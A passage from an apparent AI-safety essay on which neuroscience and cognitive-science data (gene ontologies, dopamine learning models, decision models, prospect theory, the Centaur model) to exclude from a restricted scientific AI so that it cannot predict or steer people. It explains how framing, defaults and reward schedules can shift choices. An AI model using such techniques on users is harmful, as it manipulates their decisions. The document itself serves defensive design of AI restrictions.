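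Behavioural information is harder to remove from gene names. Geneticists named the fruit fly gene *Shaker* after mutants whose legs shake under ether, and it turned out to encode a potassium channel. They named another gene, *dunce*, which encodes an enzyme, after mutants that fail to learn which smell comes before an electric shock. A developer could replace such names with accession numbers, but the system would then have trouble with most of the literature. The names reveal so little about people that they are probably not worth removing.

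### What happens when a gene is missing

The largest organised source of behavioural results at this tier is studies of knock-out mice, in which researchers have disabled one gene. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, 21 institutes in 15 countries, aims to do this for every protein-coding gene in the mouse. Wilson and colleagues report that by 2025 it had data on 9,277 genes and had identified 113,803 significant phenotypes, meaning measurable differences from normal mice in traits such as blood chemistry, anatomy and behaviour.

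Much of the behavioural data comes from the open-field test, in which a mouse explores an empty arena. Anxious mice tend to stay near the walls, so researchers record how far and how fast the animal moves in the centre and at the edges. They can give a gene the label "hyperactivity" based on any one of several such measurements. The label is an interpretation of the recorded distances and speeds, and it leaves out most of their detail.

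A gene record can mix such labels with purely medical findings. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Mammalian Phenotype Ontology Annotations* list three results for the gene *Snx25*. Mice with one disabled copy have an enlarged left heart chamber and are hyperactive, while those with two disabled copies die before weaning. Deleting the whole record would lose a finding that matters to cardiologists, so the developer should remove only the hyperactivity label.

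Other researchers then reuse the results to study people. *Conserved NT5C2 links context-specific behaviors with psychiatric and metabolic risk*, from January 2026, combined the consortium's data on mice without *Nt5c2* with experiments on fruit flies. The mice startled less at loud noises and entered the centre of the open field less often. The evidence is fairly weak, because several measurements passed only a nominal threshold, which doesn't correct for the number of tests. Even so, the title already connects a disabled mouse gene to psychiatric risk in humans.

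The consortium makes this kind of connection automatically, using an algorithm called PhenoDigm to score how closely each knock-out mouse resembles each human single-gene disorder. The algorithm matches standard terms for mouse abnormalities with standard terms for human symptoms. Wilson and colleagues report 1,435 candidate mouse models that reproduce at least one feature of the corresponding human disease. For a bleeding disorder, the algorithm might match unusually large platelets in both species, which is unproblematic, but for a psychiatric disorder it might match a mouse that avoids open spaces with a patient who reports anxiety.

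### Counting the behaviour terms

These standard terms come from ontologies, hierarchical vocabularies that let computers compare descriptions from different laboratories. The Gene Ontology describes genes under three aspects. Molecular function terms, such as "catalysis" and "transport", describe what a gene's product does at the molecular level, but not where, when or in what context. The other two aspects are the part of the cell where the product works and the wider biological process it contributes to. Behaviour is classified as a biological process.

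Virtual Fly Brain's *behavior* page gives the Gene Ontology's definition, which covers only animals' responses that involve the nervous system. It also includes an instruction for curators to attach a more specific term beneath "behavior" to a gene instead of the general term. A developer can easily write a short program that starts at "behavior", follows the hierarchy down and deletes everything it finds. The program would miss a few related terms, such as "cognition", which the Gene Ontology lists under nervous system processes.

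The number of behaviour terms varies by vocabulary. Ontobee's *Mental Functioning Ontology* page lists 220 terms reused from the Gene Ontology, including "behavioral fear response" and "behavioral response to cocaine", but this overcounts behaviours because many of the terms are for the effects of venom. Ontobee's *Neuro Behavior Ontology* page lists 940 terms from a vocabulary dedicated to behaviour. The mouse vocabulary uses 162 of these, according to Ontobee's *Mammalian Phenotype Ontology* page, including "alcohol consumption" and "aggressive behavior towards humans". Ontobee's *Human Phenotype Ontology* page lists 67, including "impulsive behavior" and "hallucination", though a few are only linking words such as "has_participant".

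These numbers are small compared with those for all phenotype terms. *Mouse Genome Informatics (MGI)* lists more than 13,000 terms in the mouse vocabulary and over 360,000 uses of them. But a single behavioural term can cover a lot of data. The Mouse Phenome Database's *MP ontology navigation* page shows 786 links between measurements and "abnormal anxiety-related response". The database has another 45 for "abnormal depression-related behavior", which it defines partly as a failure to seek pleasurable stimuli. *Analyzing gene expression data in mice with the Neuro Behavior Ontology* (2014) had already attached behaviour terms to more than 1,000 mouse genes.

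Some collections exist because of a human diagnosis. By October 2025, SFARI's *Mouse Models* database covered 333 genes and 2,139 mouse models and rescue lines for autism research. MSigDB's *Human Gene Set* for "behavioral response to ethanol" contains 14 human genes. A developer can remove the labels from the SFARI database and still have useful biology, although the choice of genes will still reflect autism. The MSigDB set is only a label and a list of genes, so it isn't worth keeping without the label.

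Deleting whole vocabularies would be a mistake. The Neuro Behavior Ontology includes absence seizures, Lennox-Gastaut syndrome (a severe childhood epilepsy) and the Golgi tendon reflex (which protects muscles from too much force). None of these involves a choice, but a system for epilepsy research would need the first two. Someone therefore has to go through the terms and keep those for seizures, reflexes and basic movement.

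The other labels matter more in combination than individually. A system that has them can look up which proteins affect anxiety or alcohol consumption and then search for compounds that act on those proteins. A single finding seems less useful. Knowing that a mouse without *Snx25* runs around more does not help anyone predict a shopper's next purchase, and gene knockout cannot be used on customers. Removing the labels also gives overseers the clear signal that Garrabrant wanted, since any reasoning about anxiety then has no legitimate source.

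### Channel genes and psychiatric diagnoses

Ion channel genes are also linked to psychiatric conditions. The gene *CACNA1C* encodes a calcium channel that works in both the heart and the brain. A rare mutation in it causes Timothy syndrome, in which dangerous heart rhythms often occur with autism. Much more common variants of the gene are found more often in people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia than in other people. Wilson and colleagues have loaded a public catalogue of such associations into their database, so a system trained on it could connect a mouse gene to a human diagnosis in a couple of steps.

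Each common genetic variant carries very little information. Suppose half the population has a variant that raises the risk of a disorder from 0.91% to 1.09%. Knowing whether a person carries it provides about 0.00006 bits of information about the diagnosis. A predictor that is right about 60% of choices between two equally likely options provides nearly 500 times as much information about each choice. The diagnosis is also only distantly related to any particular choice.

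Not all genetic data are safe, because researchers add up thousands of variants to give each person a single score. Some have done so for self-reported willingness to take risks, which is much closer to a choice than bipolar disorder is. To build such a score, they need many people's genomes together with their diagnoses or questionnaire answers. Those answers are human behavioural data, whatever the file is called. The developer can admit the channel's structure, its currents and its role in the heart, remove the psychiatric associations, and exclude the individual records they came from.

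The table shows how the same reasoning applies to the main kinds of data at this tier. "Labels" means any words or codes that refer to behaviour, mood, psychiatric diagnosis or drug experience.

| Data | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Channel currents, voltages and Hodgkin–Huxley equations | Admit | They describe how a membrane responds, with no term for a goal or a choice |
| Protein sequences, structures and binding strengths | Admit | They describe molecules, and psychological effects come in only through added text |
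| Timing rules for two connected cells | Admit | They contain no reward and no wiring, and better learning rules are already common knowledge |
| Gene Ontology terms for molecular function and cell location | Admit | They leave out the wider process, which is where behaviour appears |
| Records of seizures and simple reflexes | Admit | They involve no choice, even when an ontology files them under behaviour |
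| Single-cell gene expression from human donors | Admit with labels removed | The counts are harmless, but donor files can include diagnoses and causes of death |
| Knock-out mouse records | Admit with labels removed | Findings on the heart, blood and survival are useful without the open-field results |
| Entries on neuromodulator receptors | Admit with labels removed | Binding and signalling survive without the effects on mood, which could guide attempts at influence |
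| Disease records for channel genes such as *CACNA1C* | Admit with labels removed | The heart findings can stay, while the psychiatric associations point towards human behaviour |
| Learning rules gated by reward, including dopamine timing in slices | Exclude | They are procedures for learning from reward, and they work with or without the label |
| Matches between mouse behaviour and human psychiatric symptoms | Exclude | Their only purpose is to carry findings about behaviour from mice to people |
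| Similarity scores from language models | Exclude | They can preserve the meaning of deleted words |
| Individual genomes with diagnoses or questionnaire answers | Exclude | They record what particular people reported or did |

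## How brain circuits explain choices in animals and people

The reward-gated learning rule was one of the few parts of the molecular tier that a developer had to exclude outright. It is central to the systems tier because researchers there record brain activity in animals as they learn and choose. These researchers have worked out two procedures precisely enough to run on a computer. Reward prediction error describes how an animal learns what is worth choosing, and evidence accumulation describes how it decides when what it sees is unclear. Most of the evidence comes from monkeys and rodents, so how useful either procedure is as a human model depends on how well it also describes people.

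### Learning from errors in prediction

Let V(s) be the total reward an animal expects from situation s onwards. If the animal receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, the reward prediction error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The animal then adjusts V(s) by a fraction of δ set by the learning rate α. Engineers call this temporal-difference learning. It compares predictions from successive moments, so the learner can correct itself before the final outcome.

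Suppose a light comes on, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and the learning rate is 0.1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the first drop produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.1. The second drop produces an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. After ten trials the expectation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If no juice follows the next light, the error is 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, and the expectation falls to 0.59.

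The light produces an error too, because the animal doesn't know when it will come on and so expects nothing just before it does. With γ set to 1, the error at the light after ten trials is 0 + 0.65 − 0 = 0.65, and the error at the juice is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. As training continues, the error moves entirely from the juice to the light.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey earned juice by touching a lever when a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they responded to the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between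 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved like this. They responded in the same way to apple and to juice, and a puff of air to the hand did not make them fire.

The equation also explains an odd result from experiments on rats. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a sound with the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. A rule that only linked things that occur together would also have linked the sound with food.

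In later work, dopamine responses matched the calculated error more closely. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that they followed it closely from one step to the next in a task with several steps. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* cites experiments that used light to control dopamine neurons in rhesus monkeys, and these suggest that the signal helps cause learning.

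### Where the dopamine account is in dispute

Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing has much more room to rise than to fall. A burst can therefore represent a positive error in predicting reward better than a pause can represent a negative error of the same size. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that this asymmetry can mislead experimenters. When rewards are random, prediction errors persist, and averaging the asymmetric responses over many trials produces a steady rise in activity before the reward. Other researchers had interpreted such a rise as a separate signal of uncertainty.

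The equation has more difficulty explaining inference. Suppose an animal repeatedly sees a picture followed by a tone, with no reward, and later learns that the tone alone brings juice. The simplest version of the equation gives the picture no value, because juice never followed it. Yet *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes dopamine neurons responding to cues like the picture. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found the same in rats. The neurons still seemed to signal prediction errors, but the predictions drew on what the animal could infer as well as on rewards it had received.

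The prediction error may not concern reward alone. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, argued that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected, such as a change in the kind of food. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a long debate over how much the signal contains beyond a single number for value. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine helps an animal trace a reward back to its likely causes rather than signalling a forward prediction error, though this is still disputed.

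These challenges matter less to a designer of restricted AI than to a neuroscientist, because they concern what a group of cells does, and a computer can run the equation whatever those cells do. But they suggest that the simple equation leaves out part of how even a rat chooses.

### Settling on an answer from noisy evidence

Animals sometimes have to decide when they can hardly make out what is in front of them, and learning what is valuable doesn't explain how they do it. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, which represents the decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves up or down until it reaches a threshold, at +a for one answer or −a for the other. Its average speed v, called the drift, is higher when the evidence is clearer, and its random noise has size s. Over a short time Δt, the total changes by vΔt plus a random amount with a standard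 deviation of s√Δt.

The probability of reaching the correct threshold is:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The average time to reach either threshold is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²). With a and s both set to 1 and time in seconds, the two formulas give:

| Drift v | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |

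The model therefore explains accuracy and speed together, and why haste causes mistakes. Halving the threshold at a drift of 1 cuts the average time from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds and accuracy from 88% to 73%.

In the best-known tests, from the late 1980s onwards, William Newsome, Michael Shadlen and their colleagues showed monkeys a patch of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random. The monkey reported the shared direction by looking to one side and earned juice if it was right. Monkeys answered faster and more accurately when more dots moved together, as the model predicts. In a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, neurons linked to one of the two answers fired at an increasing rate as the monkey watched, and the rate rose more steeply when the motion was clearer. When the monkey could answer whenever it liked, the rate reached about the same level just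 before the eyes moved, whatever the strength of the motion, which looks very much like a total reaching a threshold. In a separate motion-sensitive area, applying a small electric current to neurons that respond most to one direction made the monkeys report that direction more often.

A rising neural signal doesn't prove that the cells carrying it make the decision. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* notes that researchers have sometimes silenced areas with such signals and seen little change in behaviour. Either other areas make the decision, or they can take over when these areas are silenced.

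The model predicts people's choices less well than its neat curves suggest. At a drift of 1, it gives the correct answer a probability of 88%, which provides 0.47 bits more information than a coin toss, but an observer who can see how clear the dots are already has most of that information. The model treats the noise as random, so it can't predict which answers will be wrong. It is more useful for influencing choices. If the running total starts 0.3 of the way towards "yes", a person with no evidence either way will say yes 65% of the time. At a drift of 2 towards "yes", the same head start raises the rate only from 98% to 99.5%. A default option on a form might work like this, in which case it would most sway people who have little reason to prefer either option.

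### Choice signals across the whole mouse brain

In the monkey experiments, researchers studied a few brain areas they had picked in advance. The search was much broader in the wheel-turning mice because 12 laboratories ran the same task and together placed 699 probes across the brain.

The task had a hidden pattern. After 90 balanced trials, the image appeared on one side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials, then the favoured side switched without warning. On some trials the image had no contrast, so the mouse had to guess. Trained mice were right on 81.4% of all trials and on 58.7% of the guesses. A mouse that always knew the favoured side could have guessed right about 80% of the time, so the mice used the pattern, but poorly. They needed five to ten trials to adjust after a switch.

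The recordings yielded 621,733 units, many of which mixed signals from several cells. Of these, 75,708 passed strict checks as single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them from 201 regions. With the other variables held constant, only 0.5% of neurons tracked the side of the image in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. About 4% tracked the coming choice in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Image signals appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, and after about 42 milliseconds in the primary visual cortex. Some of the earliest choice signals arose almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex, but the strongest were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Earlier studies of such decisions had often examined the midbrain, but the signals in the hindbrain and cerebellum were a new finding.

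The researchers could tell from activity in almost any region whether the mouse had just been right, and in many regions they could do so almost perfectly. Some of this signal probably reflects licking, since mice drink the water they earn. The researchers could also read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions. The choice signals came before any detectable wheel movement, but they could still reflect preparation to move as well as the decision itself. The data do rule out the idea that only a small set of areas handles a task like this. Chang and colleagues have since traced where and when decisions about movement emerge in mice that lick in learned sequences.

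Filtering by brain area would work poorly for a developer, because the map shows that choices would still be readable in the hindbrain after every recording from the "decision areas" was deleted. Deleting the columns that list each mouse's choices and rewards would not help much either, because a model could recover both from the spikes. It would be safer to remove the whole period in which the animal works for reward. A restricted AI could keep the recordings from the end of most sessions, when the researchers mapped which part of the visual scene each neuron responded to, because those recordings contain no task.

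### Drugs that change how people learn

Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, tested whether dopamine plays the same part in human choice. Thirteen healthy volunteers took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine; thirteen took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors; and thirteen took a placebo. Each person lay in an fMRI scanner and chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. One symbol won £1 on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and the volunteers had to learn which was which. Another pair of symbols worked the same way with losses.

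People on L-DOPA won £66.70 on average, against £61.00 for those on haloperidol. Their losses hardly differed, at £26.70 and £28.90. The drugs had no significant effect on mood ratings or response times. Pessiglione and colleagues also used scans of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine, to estimate the effective value of a £1 win. It was £1.29 on L-DOPA and £0.71 on haloperidol. With those values in place of £1, a simple learning model reproduced the two groups' choices. The model updates the value of a symbol by a fraction of the prediction error, then picks the more valuable symbol with a probability that depends on the difference between the two values.

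The behavioural result, which appeared to connect findings about juice rewards in monkeys to money rewards in people, has not held up well. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* points out that the earlier study's groups were small and that the brain signal on L-DOPA was stronger only in comparison with haloperidol, not with placebo. Its own L-DOPA results also contrast with the earlier ones. In *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023) set out to repeat the half of the experiment in which people could win money, with 31 men who each took both drugs and a placebo on different days. The men chose the better symbol on 84.3% of trials on L-DOPA, 84.0% on haloperidol and 87.1% on placebo, differences too small to count as evidence of an effect.

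Chakroun and colleagues used higher doses than the earlier study and left out the losing symbols, an omission they think contributed to the different result. A low dose of haloperidol can also increase dopamine release, so the two drugs may not have had opposite effects.

Chakroun and colleagues combined the two procedures in a model where the difference between the learned values of the symbols sets the drift, so a person decides faster and more reliably as the values move apart. Both drugs lowered the decision threshold, though this result was firmer for haloperidol. Dopamine drugs may therefore change how much evidence people want before they act, as well as or instead of how they learn.

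None of this gives anyone much power to steer a person's choices. At best, L-DOPA made volunteers a little better at finding whichever symbol paid more, and it did not push them towards a symbol the experimenter chose. Controlling the rewards influences choices much more strongly. If a machine pays out 1 on half of all plays, the player's expectation settles near 0.5, and every win still produces a prediction error of about +0.5, however long the person plays. Slot machines exploit unpredictable payouts of this kind, which their designers found to be effective without using dopamine recordings.

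### Small networks that fit both animals and people

Fitting the same kind of model to animals and to people and comparing the predictions tests transfer between them more directly than a drug study, which tests one part of the procedure. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar did this in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), using six tasks in which a subject chooses repeatedly and the best option changes. Their recurrent networks predicted each choice from the previous choice and its outcome, along with a few numbers carried forward from choice to choice as a running memory.

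Networks with one to four of these running numbers predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 established models, including ones based on reward prediction error. The networks were small enough for the researchers to see how they worked. In a monkey's network, the value of an option that was chosen but not rewarded drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in the usual models it drifts towards zero. When the researchers added this drift to a standard learning model, its predictions nearly matched the network's.

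The same method worked for people, in three tasks with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants. The best networks needed 5 to 20 running numbers, partly because the tasks were harder. Each person made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network from scratch, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on everyone's choices and used it to train a small one for each person. In one mouse task, this approach cut the number of choices needed to beat the standard models from 3,000 to 350.

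The result supports limited transfer from mice to people. The network's design carried over, but the fitted numbers did not, and each person's network still depended on records of human choices. *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks* (Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski, 2023) examines how strategies differ between those two species, so a model of a monkey's choices may not describe a person's.

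These networks started with almost no theory of learning and recovered the procedure from the choices alone. Excluding procedures may therefore gain a developer little, because a system with enough human records could rebuild much of what was deleted. In these tasks, records of people's choices looked more dangerous than the neuroscience of how they made them.

### How much of a person's choice this explains

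These models do reasonably well in laboratory games with symbols and points, though much of their success comes from how predictable the games make people's choices. Somebody who knows which symbol earns the most points and assumes that people will find it can predict most late choices without any equation. The learning rule helps mainly in the early trials and after the best option changes. Ji-An and colleagues describe their improvements over older models as numerically modest in some cases and warn that the method may not scale to more complex tasks. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) reports that hand-built models often fail to capture human choices even in simple tasks, and examines how people's memory of past outcomes might explain the gap.

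Outside the laboratory, the equation's main gap is the reward, r, which it takes as given. A drop of juice is easy to score, but the equation doesn't specify how much a particular woman values a quiet street, her sister's good opinion or a seat at the opera. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) reviewed brain-imaging studies and found a consistent set of responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to cultural objects. The brain seems to process all of these with common machinery. But culture and personal history determine which objects count as rewards, so studying that machinery may not show what a particular person values.

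The simple rule also leaves out language. A volunteer who has spent 50 trials learning that the left symbol pays will switch at once if a trusted experimenter says that the symbols have just swapped. No reward has arrived, so the rule predicts no change. Beliefs can also change how people respond to an outcome. Two people who each lose £20 on a bet will behave differently if one blames bad luck and the other thinks the game is fixed. Many of the most important choices, such as whom to marry, come up too rarely for a person to learn much from repeated reward. In a review of dopamine models, Montague, Hyman and Cohen accepted that a full account of how the brain controls behaviour would need vastly more than these models.

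Judged by the three questions, reward prediction error and drift-diffusion provide a modest number of bits of information about choices in narrow tasks and very few in ordinary life. They help steer choices if somebody controls the rewards, the deadline or the default. They help most with copying human decisions, because each is a working procedure for part of what people do. Large models from the cognitive tier, trained on records of human choices, fill in some of what is missing.

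### Byrnes's worry about building agents

Another reason to keep such procedures away from an AI concerns building agents rather than predicting people. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023), a physicist who now works on AI safety, worries that understanding how the brain learns would help somebody build a powerful artificial agent. He divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning procedures, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including working out what counts as a reward. He thinks human social instincts, such as compassion, depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

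Byrnes would like researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex much later. If they understood the cortex first, people could build agents that learn as well as humans do before anyone knew how to give them a drive to be kind. Understanding the cortex later would also leave more time for safety research. He complains that the field does the reverse, because nearly all the scientists with the best feel for algorithms work on the brain's learning systems.

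Machine learning already has these procedures. Schultz and colleagues traced temporal-difference learning to work by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the early 1980s, and by 1997 engineers were using it widely. The neuroscientist David Badre, quoted by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, described the monkey results as a striking match with error signals that artificial systems relied on. The discovery about dopamine therefore taught engineers little they could use. Modern AI may not need the brain's design. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb says nervous systems aren't wired like the 1940s model from which artificial networks descend, yet those networks now solve problems that scientists had failed to solve for decades.

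This reply works for reward prediction error and drift-diffusion, which any textbook explains, but less well for the cortex. Byrnes is concerned about a learning procedure that nobody has yet worked out. The history of temporal-difference learning partly supports him, since Sutton and Barto were inspired by data on how animals learn. His argument also depends on his expectation that language models would level off before they transformed the world. They have kept improving since he wrote, which makes the brain a less necessary source of ideas. A careful developer could still keep out unpublished or speculative work on cortical learning while leaving in the textbook rules.

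The same reply weakens one reason for the line drawn earlier. A system that knows computer science can still copy people almost as well after a developer deletes the procedure from its knowledge of neuroscience. But the deletion also removes the links between the procedure and people, such as which drugs alter it and who learns quickly from wins but slowly from losses. Those links are still worth removing because they are useful for steering people.

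Byrnes's priorities conflict most sharply with those of Kumar and Garrabrant over the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes wants the circuits behind human social drives studied first, because researchers might learn from them how to build a kind machine. Somebody who fears manipulation would consider those circuits among the worst things to teach a scientific AI. People could resolve this conflict by doing that research themselves, or with other tools, and leaving it out of the restricted system.

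### Sorting circuits by entanglement

The mouse map shows that brain area is a poor way to select recordings made during a task. Brain area is still useful for sorting textbooks, anatomy and research on disease, which cover what a circuit normally does.

The retina turns light into spikes, and its circuits sharpen edges and adjust to brightness. Knowing how these circuits work helps predict what a person can see, but rarely what the person will do in response. Circuits in the spinal cord also explain little about choice. They produce reflexes and much of the rhythm of walking, and they pass on or dampen pain signals from the body. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the leg kicks without the patient deciding to move it.

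The cerebellum learns, and the mouse map shows strong choice signals there, but much of its learning corrects movements, as when a tennis player's serve improves. A rule for improving a serve contains no goal beyond the intended movement, so a developer can include this rule and exclude only recordings from animals that work for reward.

Entanglement rises steeply in circuits that assign value. The hypothalamus helps control hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, help select actions and learn from their results. The amygdala links sights and sounds with danger and reward, and the prefrontal cortex supports planning, using rules and comparing options. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* lists value signals in the amygdala, the striatum, two parts of the prefrontal cortex, and parietal and motor areas.

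| Circuit | Entanglement | What a restricted AI can learn | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Very low | All of its wiring and signals | Nothing, apart from people's reports of what they saw |
| Spinal cord | Very low | Reflexes, walking, the relay of pain signals | Patients' descriptions of pain |
| Visual and hearing areas | Low | Responses to sights and sounds in animals with no task | Recordings made while an animal chooses for reward |
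| Cerebellum | Low to medium | Wiring, coordination, correction of movements | Recordings made while an animal chooses for reward |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Mixed | Breathing, sleep, temperature, hormones | Circuits for appetite, fear and social drives |
| Basal ganglia | High | Anatomy, cell types, control of movement | Learning from reward, habit, addiction |
| Amygdala | High | Anatomy, cell types, its part in seizures | Learned fear, value, responses to faces |
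| Prefrontal cortex | Very high | Anatomy and cell types | Value, planning, self-control, social judgement |

The basal ganglia illustrate a drawback of this sorting. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons that supply the striatum, and L-DOPA is a standard treatment for the resulting stiffness and slowness. *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* reports that dopamine drugs can strengthen learning from good outcomes, weaken learning from bad ones and make people more impulsive. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble or overeat compulsively. An AI restricted to knowledge about movement could design a better drug for stiffness but could not foresee the gambling, so human clinicians would have to check for it in every trial.

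## How human cognitive neuroscience predicts and decodes people

Psychologists had a mathematical theory of how people gamble before fMRI existed. Suppose a woman can take $50 for certain or toss a coin for $120. The toss pays 0.5 × 120 = $60 on average, so if she cared only about the average she would toss. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes this sum in two places. It replaces an amount of money x with a subjective value v(x), which grows more slowly than the money does, and it replaces a probability p with a weight w(p). For gains:

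v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The exponents are typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from volunteers' choices in 1992. With them, $50 has a value of 31.3 and $120 a value of 67.6. The theory gives the even chance a weight of only 0.42, so the gamble is worth 0.42 × 67.6, or 28.4, and the theory predicts that she takes the $50. It also predicts that she values the gamble about as much as $45 in cash, so she would toss the coin if the sure sum were $40.

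The theory is just as useful to someone else who wants to change her choice. In the theory, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and the weighting exponent is slightly different for losses, at 0.69. Suppose the host gives her $120 first, then asks her either to hand back $70 or to toss a coin to decide whether she loses all of it or none. The possible final amounts are the same as before. But if she thinks of the $120 as hers, the sure loss has a value of −95 and the gamble −69, so the theory now predicts that she tosses the coin.

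These few lines of algebra are therefore a human model, because they predict which option most people prefer, help steer people, and can be run by a machine. They mention no part of the brain, so a developer who removed only neuroscience would leave them in. Removing the theory isn't enough either if the data remain. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a neural network that learned from people's choices in about 13,000 gambling problems. The network recovered the shape of prospect theory's value curve without being given it, and captured regularities that 21 existing theories had missed.

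### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

Prospect theory covers one kind of choice. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model meant to cover any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. The team collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They used this collection, called Psych-101, to fine-tune, or train further, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning increased the number of parameters by only 0.15% and took about five days on one graphics processor.

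Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people did. They also tested the models on experiments that were not in Psych-101. In one, volunteers played a familiar treasure-hunting game with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another added a third option to a two-option game, and another used logic questions based on an American law school entrance test.

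| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The losses use natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. For new people in known experiments, the extra training improved predictions by about 0.2 bits per response. Centaur typically gave people's actual responses a probability of 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model once for everybody. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out.

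### What Centaur's critics found

Several critics suspect that Centaur makes little use of the experiments and mostly continues patterns in people's earlier answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could predict people better than the cognitive models without any description of the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer J. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four. Given only the earlier key presses, it beat them on two.

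The instruction to answer J is a weaker test than it seems, because the rest of the transcript showed volunteers pressing other keys, and a good predictor of people should ignore an instruction that they were ignoring. Centaur also did best with the prompt intact. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks do not refute the broader programme, although he thought the criticism had shifted the burden of proof.

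Experiments by Oh and Gobet count against the strongest version of the complaint. Oh and Gobet used Centaur's method to train fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then blanked out what the volunteers had seen and the results they had got, but left their choices in place. The models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well these models performed with the full information, though the same may not be true of Centaur itself.

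Copying people's behaviour is a harder test for a model than predicting their next choice. Namazova and colleagues used a game in which one of two options pays out 80% of the time until trial 50, when the other takes over. A program that always expects a player to repeat the last choice will be right on most trials, but it may never switch when it plays alone. Centaur predicted people's choices in this game well, but in some runs where it played alone it stuck with the losing option to the end. It also failed to explore as people do in a game called the horizon task. Binz and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for that game, with Centaur scoring 54.1 when playing alone and people scoring 52.8. Each group tested Centaur playing alone on only three tasks, so its ability to copy people remains in doubt.

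Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a word or two in 30 moral scenarios to look for cases where language models fail to match people. People gave an average rating of −2.94 to a man cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, and 0.48 when he did it to shave him. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave −3.90 and −3.82. Schröder and colleagues also report notable gaps between Centaur and people on such rewordings.

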